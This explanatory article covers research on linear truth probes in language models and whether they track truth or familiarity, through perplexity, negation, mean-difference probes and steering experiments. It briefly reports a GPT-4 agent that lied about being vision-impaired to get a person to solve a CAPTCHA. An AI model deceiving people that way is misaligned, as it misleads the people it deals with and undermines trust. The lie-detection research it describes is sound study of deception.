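# Do language models track truth separately from familiarity?

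## What it means to track truth rather than familiarity

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Engineers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing, called the training text. At this stage, nobody marks which sentences in that writing are true. Yet when researchers examine the numbers a finished model computes while processing a statement, they find patterns that separate true statements from false ones. Many hope to use these patterns to detect when a model says something false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth in natural text is correlated with style, topic and how often a claim occurs, so a pattern that seems to track truth may actually track one of these instead. True statements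 tend to be repeated, expected and widely believed, so on most lists of facts a signal of familiarity would look just like a signal of truth.

### Inside the model

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream to computer memory, where one part of the machine can store information for another to use. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour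 Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

At each token, a language model can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so it has access to the whole statement only at the end. Researchers therefore usually look for truth value at the final word or the full stop after it.

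They look with a probe, a small classifier. They collect statements whose truth value they already know, run them through the model, save the activations at the chosen position and fit the classifier to those. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

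Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Training the probe changes only the weights $\mathbf{w}$, not the language model. We can picture $\mathbf{x}$ as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and $\mathbf{w}$ as an arrow through that space. The further along the arrow a statement lies, the more strongly the probe classifies it as true. If true and false statements separate along the arrow, the arrow is called a truth direction.

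Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the probe ranks almost every pair in reverse.

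A high AUC shows that the activations carry something that correlates with the labels, but not what that something is or whether the model uses it. In an example from Millière and Buckner, block letters are thrown into a pond, and someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, although the pond does not represent the word. To find out whether the model uses what a probe decodes, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes. Even if it does, the signal could be familiarity rather than truth, because either could drive the model's answers.

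### Four kinds of familiarity

"Familiarity" is a loose word. For a language model it can mean at least four things, and they come apart.

Corpus frequency is how often a claim or phrase occurs in the training text. Anyone can measure it if the developer publishes that text. Phrases are much easier to count than claims, because one claim can be worded in many ways.

The expectedness of the wording depends on grammar, word order and spelling as well as on content. Its standard measure is perplexity, which Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, define for a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ as

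$$\mathrm{PPL}(\mathbf{u}) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid \mathbf{u}_{<i})\right\}$$

where $P(u_i \mid \mathbf{u}_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to a token in view of the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a series of picks among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means expected text.

A true sentence can have a higher perplexity than a false one. For example, if each word is one token, a model might give the four tokens of "Lima is in Peru" probabilities of 1/100, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 (all the probabilities here are invented). Their product is 1/1,600, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, about 6.3. If "Chad" replaces "Peru", with a probability of 1/2,000, the sentence becomes false and its perplexity rises to about 36. But if the true sentence is reworded as "In Peru is Lima",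 with probabilities of 1/20, 1/2,000, 1/50 and 1/500, its perplexity is about 178, five times that of the false sentence.

Negation can set the two directly against each other. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the likeliest country is France, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out, and that makes the sentence false. Meanwhile their example "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, and nobody would see it coming. ("Nariz" means nose.)

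Haller and colleagues also use perplexity to estimate how well the training text covers a statement, reasoning that a decent model of its training text should give low probability to anything unlike it. This is useful when the training text is secret, but perplexity mixes how common a claim is with how it is written. A rare claim in plain English and a common claim full of typing errors can have the same perplexity.

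A model may recognize the subject of a statement, meaning the person, place or thing it is about, without having seen the statement itself. "Albert Einstein was shorter than the Eiffel Tower" has two very famous subjects, but hardly anyone has ever written it down. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines familiarity more broadly, as the likelihood that a model met related claims or entities in training, which covers both the subject and the claim. Its materials include Bikini Bottom, a fictional town in a children's cartoon that a model has very probably met, and Norminsk, a made-up name that no model should have met.

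Repetition within one conversation has nothing to do with the training text. A user pastes the same claim into a chat five times, and the model now has it in front of it five times over. Models contain components, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the odds of whatever followed it then. Millière and Buckner stress that these work even on random strings of tokens that the model cannot have memorised. By the fifth repetition, then, a claim about Norminsk may have very low perplexity, with a corpus frequency of zero and a subject the model has never met. (In people, repetition alone makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.)

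### Truth value, belief and assertion

A statement's truth value is whether it is in fact true or false, which depends on the world. Haller and colleagues explicitly adopt this sense, and Marks and Tegmark narrow it to simple, unambiguous statements of fact. Other researchers use "truth" more loosely. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that earlier studies found in models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". That may well be an accurate description of what a model could learn from text, but using it to define truth would make truth a sort of corpus frequency, and so decide in advance whether models track truth separately from familiarity.

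Truth is also different from being widely believed. The German logician Gottlob Frege insisted on this for logic, which he says in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* deals with the laws of truth, not the laws of holding something to be true. How widely a claim is believed differs in turn from how often it appears in a corpus. People rarely write down what everyone takes for granted, such as that a brick is heavier than a feather. The claim that the moon landing was a hoax fills many pages, though most people reject it.

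Many of those pages mention the hoax only to deny it. A claim's asserted status is whether a text presents it as true, denies it, supposes it, quotes it or presents it as fiction. This distinction also goes back to Frege, whose essays from 1879 onwards appear in English in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). In his notation for logic, a short vertical stroke in front of a formula marks that the writer judges its content true. Without the stroke, the formula for "unlike magnetic poles attract one another" only presents the idea, so that the reader can draw inferences from it and test it.

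In one of Frege's examples, a jury hears that if the accused was in Rome at the time of the murder, then the accused is innocent of it. The jurors can understand and accept this even if the accused was not in Rome. In what the jury heard, the words "the accused was in Rome" express a complete thought, possibly a false one, that nobody has asserted. Adding "it is true that" before those words would not change this. An actor who says them on stage asserts nothing either.

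The British philosopher Peter Geach named this the Frege point. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, argues for it largely from modus ponens: if p, then q; p; therefore q. Someone who argues this way asserts p in the second step but not the first, and the argument is valid only if p has the same content in both. So the content of p does not depend on whether it is asserted. The same is true of denial. "It is false that Lima is in Chad" contains the whole of "Lima is in Chad", since nobody can deny a thought without expressing it. The full sentence is true and the clause inside it is false, and a truth detector should classify both correctly.

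Ordinary language has no assertion stroke, a sign that marks a sentence as asserted, and this is a problem for a model that learns from print. Geach found only one rough clue in printed text, which is that a sentence standing alone between full stops in a work of nonfiction is probably an assertion. A simple count of how often a claim occurs would include denials of it, uses of it after "if" and what characters in novels say about it.

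Geach also mentions, without quite endorsing it, a rival view drawn from Spinoza that a thought may count as accepted unless some larger thought holds it in check. On this view, a boy whose mind contains nothing but a winged horse cannot help assenting to there being one. The abstract of a Collège de France (2021) symposium talk still treats this as an open alternative. The two views suggest different results from training a language model on sentences of the form "it is false that p". If content and assertion are separate from the start, the model could learn p as something false. If acceptance is the default, the model might treat p as true whenever the words "it is false that" are no longer in view.

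### Four cells

Cross truth value with a single kind of familiarity, the corpus frequency of the claim, and four cells result.

| | Claim common in training text | Claim rare or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Well-known fact: "Paris is in France." | Obscure fact: "The village of Hunstanworth is in County Durham." |
| **False** | Popular misconception: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | Invented falsehood: "The city of Palembang is in the Dominican Republic." |

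Palembang is a real city in Indonesia, and the claim about it comes from Dies and colleagues. Norminsk doesn't fit in the table because they class statements about nonexistent cities as neither true nor false.

The easy way to build a test is to write down well-known facts and make false versions by swapping in wrong answers. This fills only the top left and bottom right cells. Suppose one detector gives a point for truth, a second gives a point for familiarity, and a third gives one point for truth and two for familiarity. The third detector then gives well-known facts 3, popular misconceptions 2, obscure facts 1 and invented falsehoods 0. If tied pairs count as half a win, the three detectors have the following AUCs.

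| Detector | Well-known facts against invented falsehoods | Obscure facts against popular misconceptions | All four cells in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiarity only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both, with familiarity weighing more | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

All three detectors score perfectly on the easy test, and a million more examples of the same sort would not tell them apart. Training has the same problem, since a probe fitted only to well-known facts and invented falsehoods can match its labels by tracking either truth or familiarity. The mixed detector is perhaps the most worrying, because its 0.75 on a balanced test looks like a slightly noisy truth signal even though it ranks every popular misconception above every obscure fact.

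A sensible check on a truth probe, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies to published probes, is to train a classifier on the words of the statements alone, with no access to the model. If that classifier can separate true statements from false ones, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model tracks truth. If it fails, the wording does not reveal the labels, but the model may still have seen the true statements far more often than the false ones, which the classifier cannot detect. Matching true and false statements on corpus frequency also leaves other kinds of familiarity uncontrolled. For example, an obscure fact about a famous person, stated in fluent English, is an unfamiliar claim with familiar wording and a familiar subject. Any result about "familiarity" therefore holds only for the kind that the researchers varied.

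The top right and bottom left cells matter most for catching a model in a lie. Marks and Tegmark distinguish models that output a falsehood because they have nothing better from models that apparently have the truth available but output a falsehood anyway. Only the second case resembles lying, and recognising it requires finding out what the model believes, in the working sense of an internal state that represents a claim as true and guides the model's answers. A familiarity detector would pass a popular misconception as true and flag an obscure fact as false. Marks and Tegmark also cite an example from OpenAI in which an agent running on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be vision-impaired. A familiarity detector would be of little use there, because how often people write "I have a vision impairment" has no bearing on whether this speaker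 has one. The distinction between truth and familiarity matters at least as much for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check or trust its outputs. The questions people would most want to ask such a model have true answers that are new or contradict common opinion, and such answers are unlikely to be familiar.

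## Finding a truth direction and testing it against text probability

After fitting a probe to labelled statements, researchers test it on statements about a different topic. They change the topic because a probe trained on hundreds of statements about cities may learn only which cities are in which countries, which would not help it classify claims about chemical elements as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and much of the later work builds on it.

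### A probe tested on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables. Each true statement used a value from the correct row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and its false counterpart used a value from a different row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The probe was a small neural network, so it could draw curved boundaries between true and false statements as well as straight ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth.

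The probe was most accurate on input from the middle of LLaMA-2-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It classified 83% of statements correctly on average, where guessing would get 50%. It did best on cities (92%) and worst on elements (69%). With OPT-6.7b, a slightly older model of similar size, the best average was 71%. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples and then a new statement got only 54%. The same kind of probe also got 54% on input from BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, which suggests that the wording of the statements reveals little about whether they are true.

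Azaria and Mitchell also compared the probe with the probability that OPT gives to a whole sentence. That probability is a poor guide to truth, since it falls with every extra word. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 in 100 billion, while the probe scored them 0.03 and 0.62. Probability can also mislead when sentences are the same length. Of two six-word sentences, OPT gave the true one, "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", a probability about 400 times lower than the false one, "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", presumably because nobody needs to write the true one down. The probe scored the true sentence 0.64 and the false one 0.08. It was less accurate with unusual words. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell count as true, scored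 0.05.

The probe's results on 245 statements that OPT had written itself are more worrying than those on a few hand-picked sentences. Slightly under half of the statements were true, but the probe classified about 70% of them as true, and its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Raising the cut-off score increased accuracy to 71% at best. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe might classify any plausible sentence as true, which is the mistake a familiarity detector would make.

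### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". Probes trained on the other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on the original scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated ones. On negated statements about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%.

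Next they made the task easier by adding the affirmative version of every test fact to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The training data then included both the facts and the word "not", but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. When they reversed the setup, with negated facts in training and negated statements about companies in the test, accuracy was 57% to 63%.

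Accuracy below 50% is more informative than accuracy at 50%. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't", so a probe that measures how well words go together will classify "The Earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. But a probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18%, which is 100% minus its 82% accuracy on the un-negated statements. The actual score was around 40%, so either the probe partly accounted for the negation or the unfamiliar sentence form made its scores unreliable.

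### Two features that cancel out

To separate truth from text probability, Marks and Tegmark started with cleaner data. Their basic set has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", about cities with more than half a million people. For the false statements, they drew countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might usually be true, and a probe could learn that pattern instead of truth. A second set has 354 translations from Spanish. Each of these sets also has a version negated with "not". Another 1,980 statements compare numbers using "larger", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and 1,980 more use "smaller".

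For four of these sets, they measured how strongly a statement's truth correlates with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation coefficient $r$ ranges from −1, where true statements are consistently less probable than false ones, to 1, where they are consistently more probable. An $r$ of 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Statements | A true example | Correlation of truth with text probability |
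|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Paris is in France." | .85 |
| Cities, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Chad." | −.63 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." | .95 |
| Spanish translations, negated | "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'goat'." | −.89 |

A detector of probable text would therefore be wrong about nearly all the negated Spanish sentences, even though it would look like an excellent truth detector on the affirmative ones.

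Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may have separate features for truth and for what they call close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Suppose these features have directions $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ in activation space, at right angles to each other. A true statement contributes $+\mathbf{t}$ and a false one $-\mathbf{t}$, while a closely associated pair of words contributes $+\mathbf{a}$ and a mismatched pair $-\mathbf{a}$. "Paris is in France" is true and well matched, so it sits at $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{a}$, while "Paris is in Chad" sits at $-\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{a}$. A probe trained on such statements will learn the direction $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{a}$, because truth and association always vary together in its data.

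With "not" in the sentence, the match and the truth value point in opposite ways. "Paris is not in Chad" is true but mismatched, at $\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{a}$, and "Paris is not in France" is at $-\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{a}$. The score that the first probe gives to the true negated statement is

$$(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{a}) = |\mathbf{t}|^2 - |\mathbf{a}|^2$$

which is negative whenever association is the stronger feature. If $\mathbf{a}$ is twice as long as $\mathbf{t}$, and $\mathbf{t}$ has length 1, the true negated statement scores −3 and the false one +3, so the probe gets both wrong. If the features are equally strong, both statements score 0 and the probe can only guess.

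Training on both sets together cancels out association. The true statements sit at $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{a}$, which average to $\mathbf{t}$, and the false ones average to $-\mathbf{t}$. The line from the false average to the true one therefore runs along the truth direction alone.

Plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations fit this explanation fairly well. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations, as expected if association dominates. The two directions are at right angles in somewhat later layers and align in still later ones. Number comparisons show a similar change with model size. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements are opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter model.

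### The mean-difference probe

Averaging the true and false statements is more than a convenience for this example. Marks and Tegmark built a probe on it, which they call a mass-mean probe. It needs no gradual fitting. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}^+$ is the mean activation of the true statements and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^-$ the mean of the false ones, then

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

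where $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from before and $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations minus the overall mean.

The direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ can be right and still sort statements badly. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, truth alone would put true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an animal, then adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). True statements end up at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference between the two means is (2, 0), which correctly points along the truth axis. Yet the false statement at (1, 2) scores higher on that axis than the true one at (−1, −2), because the unrelated feature also affects the score. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes this effect, so both true statements score 1 and both false ones score −1.

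Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe finds this kind of subtraction automatically:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of activations varies together among statements with the same truth value. In the example, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ has an inverse only if there is also a little random scatter, which real activations always have. Multiplying by $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. They apply this correction only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset, because another dataset will vary in other ways. Otherwise, they use the uncorrected version.

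The direction that best separates true statements from false ones, (1, −1) in the example, may not be the direction along which the model stores truth, (1, 0). Logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted-sum probe, looks for the direction that separates best. Which direction is used makes little difference to the probe's accuracy, but it matters a good deal when researchers try to change what the model does.

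### Probes trained on likely text

Adding the negated cities to the training data made the probes more accurate on other datasets, mostly because they improved on negated Spanish translations. This is good evidence that the probes did not track probability alone, because a probe that did would get either the affirmative or the negated translations wrong. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison also had over 95% accuracy on the affirmative translations in the two larger models, with all three fitting methods. This is a weaker test, because truth and probability nearly coincide on those sentences. Training on statements and their negations did not always work. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference probe trained on cities and their negations classified poorly, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

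As a direct control, they trained probes on text that states no facts. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages, each ending with either the token the model rated most likely or the one it rated 100th most likely. Because the passages state no facts, a probe trained to distinguish the likely endings from the unlikely ones learns about text probability rather than truth.

These probes sorted the affirmative Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text. That seems right, but the control covers only one kind of familiarity, how expected the wording is, and measures that only for the final token.

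### Pushing the model along the direction

Before intervening, Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model stores the information it uses to judge a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying mattered at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They placed their probes over the full stop.

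In the main experiment they added a probe's direction to the activations there while the model read a false Spanish translation, or subtracted it while the model read a true one. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of the push on false statements is

$$\frac{\mathrm{PD}_{\text{false, pushed}} - \mathrm{PD}_{\text{false}}}{\mathrm{PD}_{\text{true}} - \mathrm{PD}_{\text{false}}}$$

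and the formula for true statements swaps the roles. If false statements average −0.8, true ones 0.8, and the push lifts the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75 (invented numbers). A value of 0 means that nothing happened. At 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
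|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, mean difference | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Both number comparisons, mean difference | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

A mean-difference direction computed only from statements about cities can nearly reverse which Spanish translations the 13-billion-parameter model classifies as true or false. The logistic regression probe classifies these translations about equally well, but its direction has roughly half the effect in that model. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information captured by the mean difference.

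The likely-text direction, in the bottom row, was designed to contain no information about truth, and its probe is a bad truth classifier overall. Yet in the smaller model it has effects of .70 and .54, against .85 and .97 for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it works because truth and probability correlate at .95 on these sentences, but they also list the result among the questions they could not answer. They tested every intervention on affirmative translations, and the two directions might have had different effects on negated ones, where probable sentences are mostly false. The pushes also differ in size, because each direction is as long as the gap between the two groups in its own training set, and the gap between likely and unlikely text need not match the one between true and false statements. The experiment shows that a truth direction can drive the model's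 answers, but it does not rule out that the probability of the text also affects them.

More than one direction has this effect. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a subspace of several dimensions in which each basis direction helps distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), traced the failure on negated statements to a plane in activation space. One direction in the plane, $\mathbf{t}_G$, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The other, $\mathbf{t}_P$, depends on polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies. It points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along a combination like $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$, and negated ones along a combination like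 $\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up both parts, and the $\mathbf{t}_P$ part pushes its output the wrong way on negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in models from different families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier that uses the general direction and accounts for polarity had 94% accuracy on simple statements, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum. Bürger and colleagues also report 93.8% accuracy outside its training data, in 52 scenarios where a model itself produces lies.

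The algebra is the same as for $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, and the similarity goes beyond the algebra. The direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side, and both sentences about Chad on the other. It sorts statements by whether the claim without the "not" is true, which on these data is the same as whether the city and the country belong together. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) uses a different method on Llama-2 and recovers the same arrangement, with three directions at right angles, one for truth, one for the truth of the unnegated claim and one for polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate directions to "true" and "false" and finds that they are not exact opposites, so the two may not even be ends of one line.

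How much each direction matters depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, it separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $\mathbf{t}_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers $\mathbf{t}_G$ accounts for more than $\mathbf{t}_P$. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the plane as a stage in the model's processing and not as a fixed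 way of representing truth. The order in which the directions emerge agrees with Marks and Tegmark's plots. But it cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine of LLaMA-30b's 60 layers, where by this account the problem should have disappeared. They also used a different model, messier statements and a more flexible probe, any of which may explain the failure.

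Negation has a limit as a test, which is easiest to see with all four combinations side by side.

| Sentence | City and country belong together | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | yes | no | yes |
| "Paris is not in France." | yes | yes | no |
| "Paris is in Chad." | no | no | no |
| "Paris is not in Chad." | no | yes | yes |

A sentence is true exactly when one of the two middle columns has a "yes" and the other a "no". So a model could produce a perfect $\mathbf{t}_G$ by checking whether the words belong together and reversing the result if the sentence contains a "not". A probe that only adds up weighted activations cannot do this reversal by itself, but the model's layers can do it first. The early layers would then represent association and the middle layers the corrected answer, which is the order that Poulis and colleagues found. But a model that first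 retrieves a fact about Paris and then applies the negation would produce the same order. Success on negated sentences therefore rules out a signal that tracks the probability of the whole sentence, but it doesn't show whether the underlying judgement about Paris and France is based on fact or association.

A reader of the Alignment Forum summary raised a related doubt about whether the general direction was an elementary feature or a combination of others. The reply on behalf of *Truth is Universal* was that a combination could not be ruled out, even one involving logical operations. The argument against a combination was that the direction keeps working on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies, which would be less likely if it were made up of other features.

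### Falsehoods as plausible as the truth

Testing whether a model tracks truth separately from text probability requires affirmative false statements that look as likely as true ones. Azaria and Mitchell's data have few of these, because swapping table entries at random produces sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated the original experiment and got nearly identical results, with an average accuracy of 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. They then replaced the false statements with more plausible ones.

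For each true statement, they filled the template with every other value in the table and measured the model's perplexity on each resulting sentence. If the true version was not among the tenth with the lowest perplexity, they assumed the model did not know the fact and dropped the statement. They kept false versions with a perplexity less than 10% above that of the true one, and drew one at random, favoring those with lower perplexity. For LLaMA-2-7b, this left 1,570 statements, half of them true. In many cases the false version had a lower perplexity than the true one, so a detector that used only perplexity would do no better than guessing, and perhaps worse.

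The probes kept most of their accuracy on the matched statements. At layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b, probes trained on the original data got 74%, and probes trained on matched statements got 77%. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On cities the two kinds of probe reached 89% and 93%, so the signal there is clearly more than perplexity. On animals they reached only 58% and 63%, down from 79% on the original statements, so much of the earlier accuracy evidently came from improbable statements such as those about flying zebras.

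The truth direction might still track association. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models give certain endings a low perplexity regardless of the subject. A false statement about a city can therefore match a true one in perplexity because it names a popular country, even though the city and country are only weakly associated. A detector that measured only the association between city and country would still distinguish the two statements. The selection also removed high-perplexity true statements, so the test contains well-known facts and plausible falsehoods but no obscure facts.

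Servedio and colleagues had the models generate both the true and the false answers. They asked a model each quiz question from TriviaQA ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time, as judged by GPT-4o mini. Probes averaged at most 59% accuracy on these answers, even when trained on other answers of the same kind. The result fits two explanations. Earlier probes may have relied on plausibility, which does little to separate true answers from false ones when the model would readily give either. Or a model that gets a question right half the time may not consistently represent either answer as true, which would leave no truth signal for a probe to find.

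### Common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that none of these controls separates truth from common belief, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the true ones are also the widely believed ones. Levinstein and Herrmann list a dozen or so properties that a probe could track instead of truth, such as being both true and commonly believed, being either true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by scientists. They treat this as a reason to doubt any belief probe that relies on labelled data.

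Negation works well for separating truth from text probability, but it can't separate truth from common belief. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" turns a true statement that almost everyone believes into a false one that almost nobody believes. Because common belief reverses along with truth, it doesn't cancel out the way association does. Matching statements for perplexity does not help much either, because people don't commonly believe false statements that name a plausible wrong country for a little-known city.

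Statements that most people get wrong would help separate truth from popular belief, but they are hard to label correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the often repeated claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If the people who check a label share a popular mistake, a probe that tracks popular belief will score better on that statement than one that tracks truth. Researchers can avoid such errors by using only misconceptions that experts have firmly refuted, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A probe that succeeds on those isn't just tracking popular belief, but it could still be tracking expert opinion or the text that corrects the mistake. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, tested eight earlier probes on models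 playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, and they call for training data in which truth is not correlated with the properties that usually accompany it.

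## How predicting text could produce a truth signal

The text used to train a language model isn't labelled true or false, yet training causes the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals, and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four probes reached an AUC of 1.

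Frequency can explain why a model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is". But truth probes usually take their activations from the end of the statement, after "Paris", where the model is predicting the text that follows. Training will favor representing whether the statement was true only if this helps the model predict later text. It could help if one false claim makes others more likely in the same text.

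### Truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trace the unevenness to authors. Some are right about most subjects, and they tend to resemble each other in other ways, for example by writing formally. Joshi and colleagues call the group's shared traits a persona. A model can better predict the claims in a passage if it can tell from the opening that the author belongs to the truthful group. To do this, the model has to represent the group in its activations, where a probe could pick up that representation as a truth signal.

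If this is right, the activations should indicate whether an answer will be truthful before the model has produced any of it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. Linear probes that had access only to the question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than guessing but not by a great deal. (F1 is a measure of accuracy suited to labels that are unequally common.)

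Further training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers on 164 others from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. The training questions had no bearing on the test questions, so Alpaca could not have learned the new answers from them. Training on ordinary quiz or search questions did not help.

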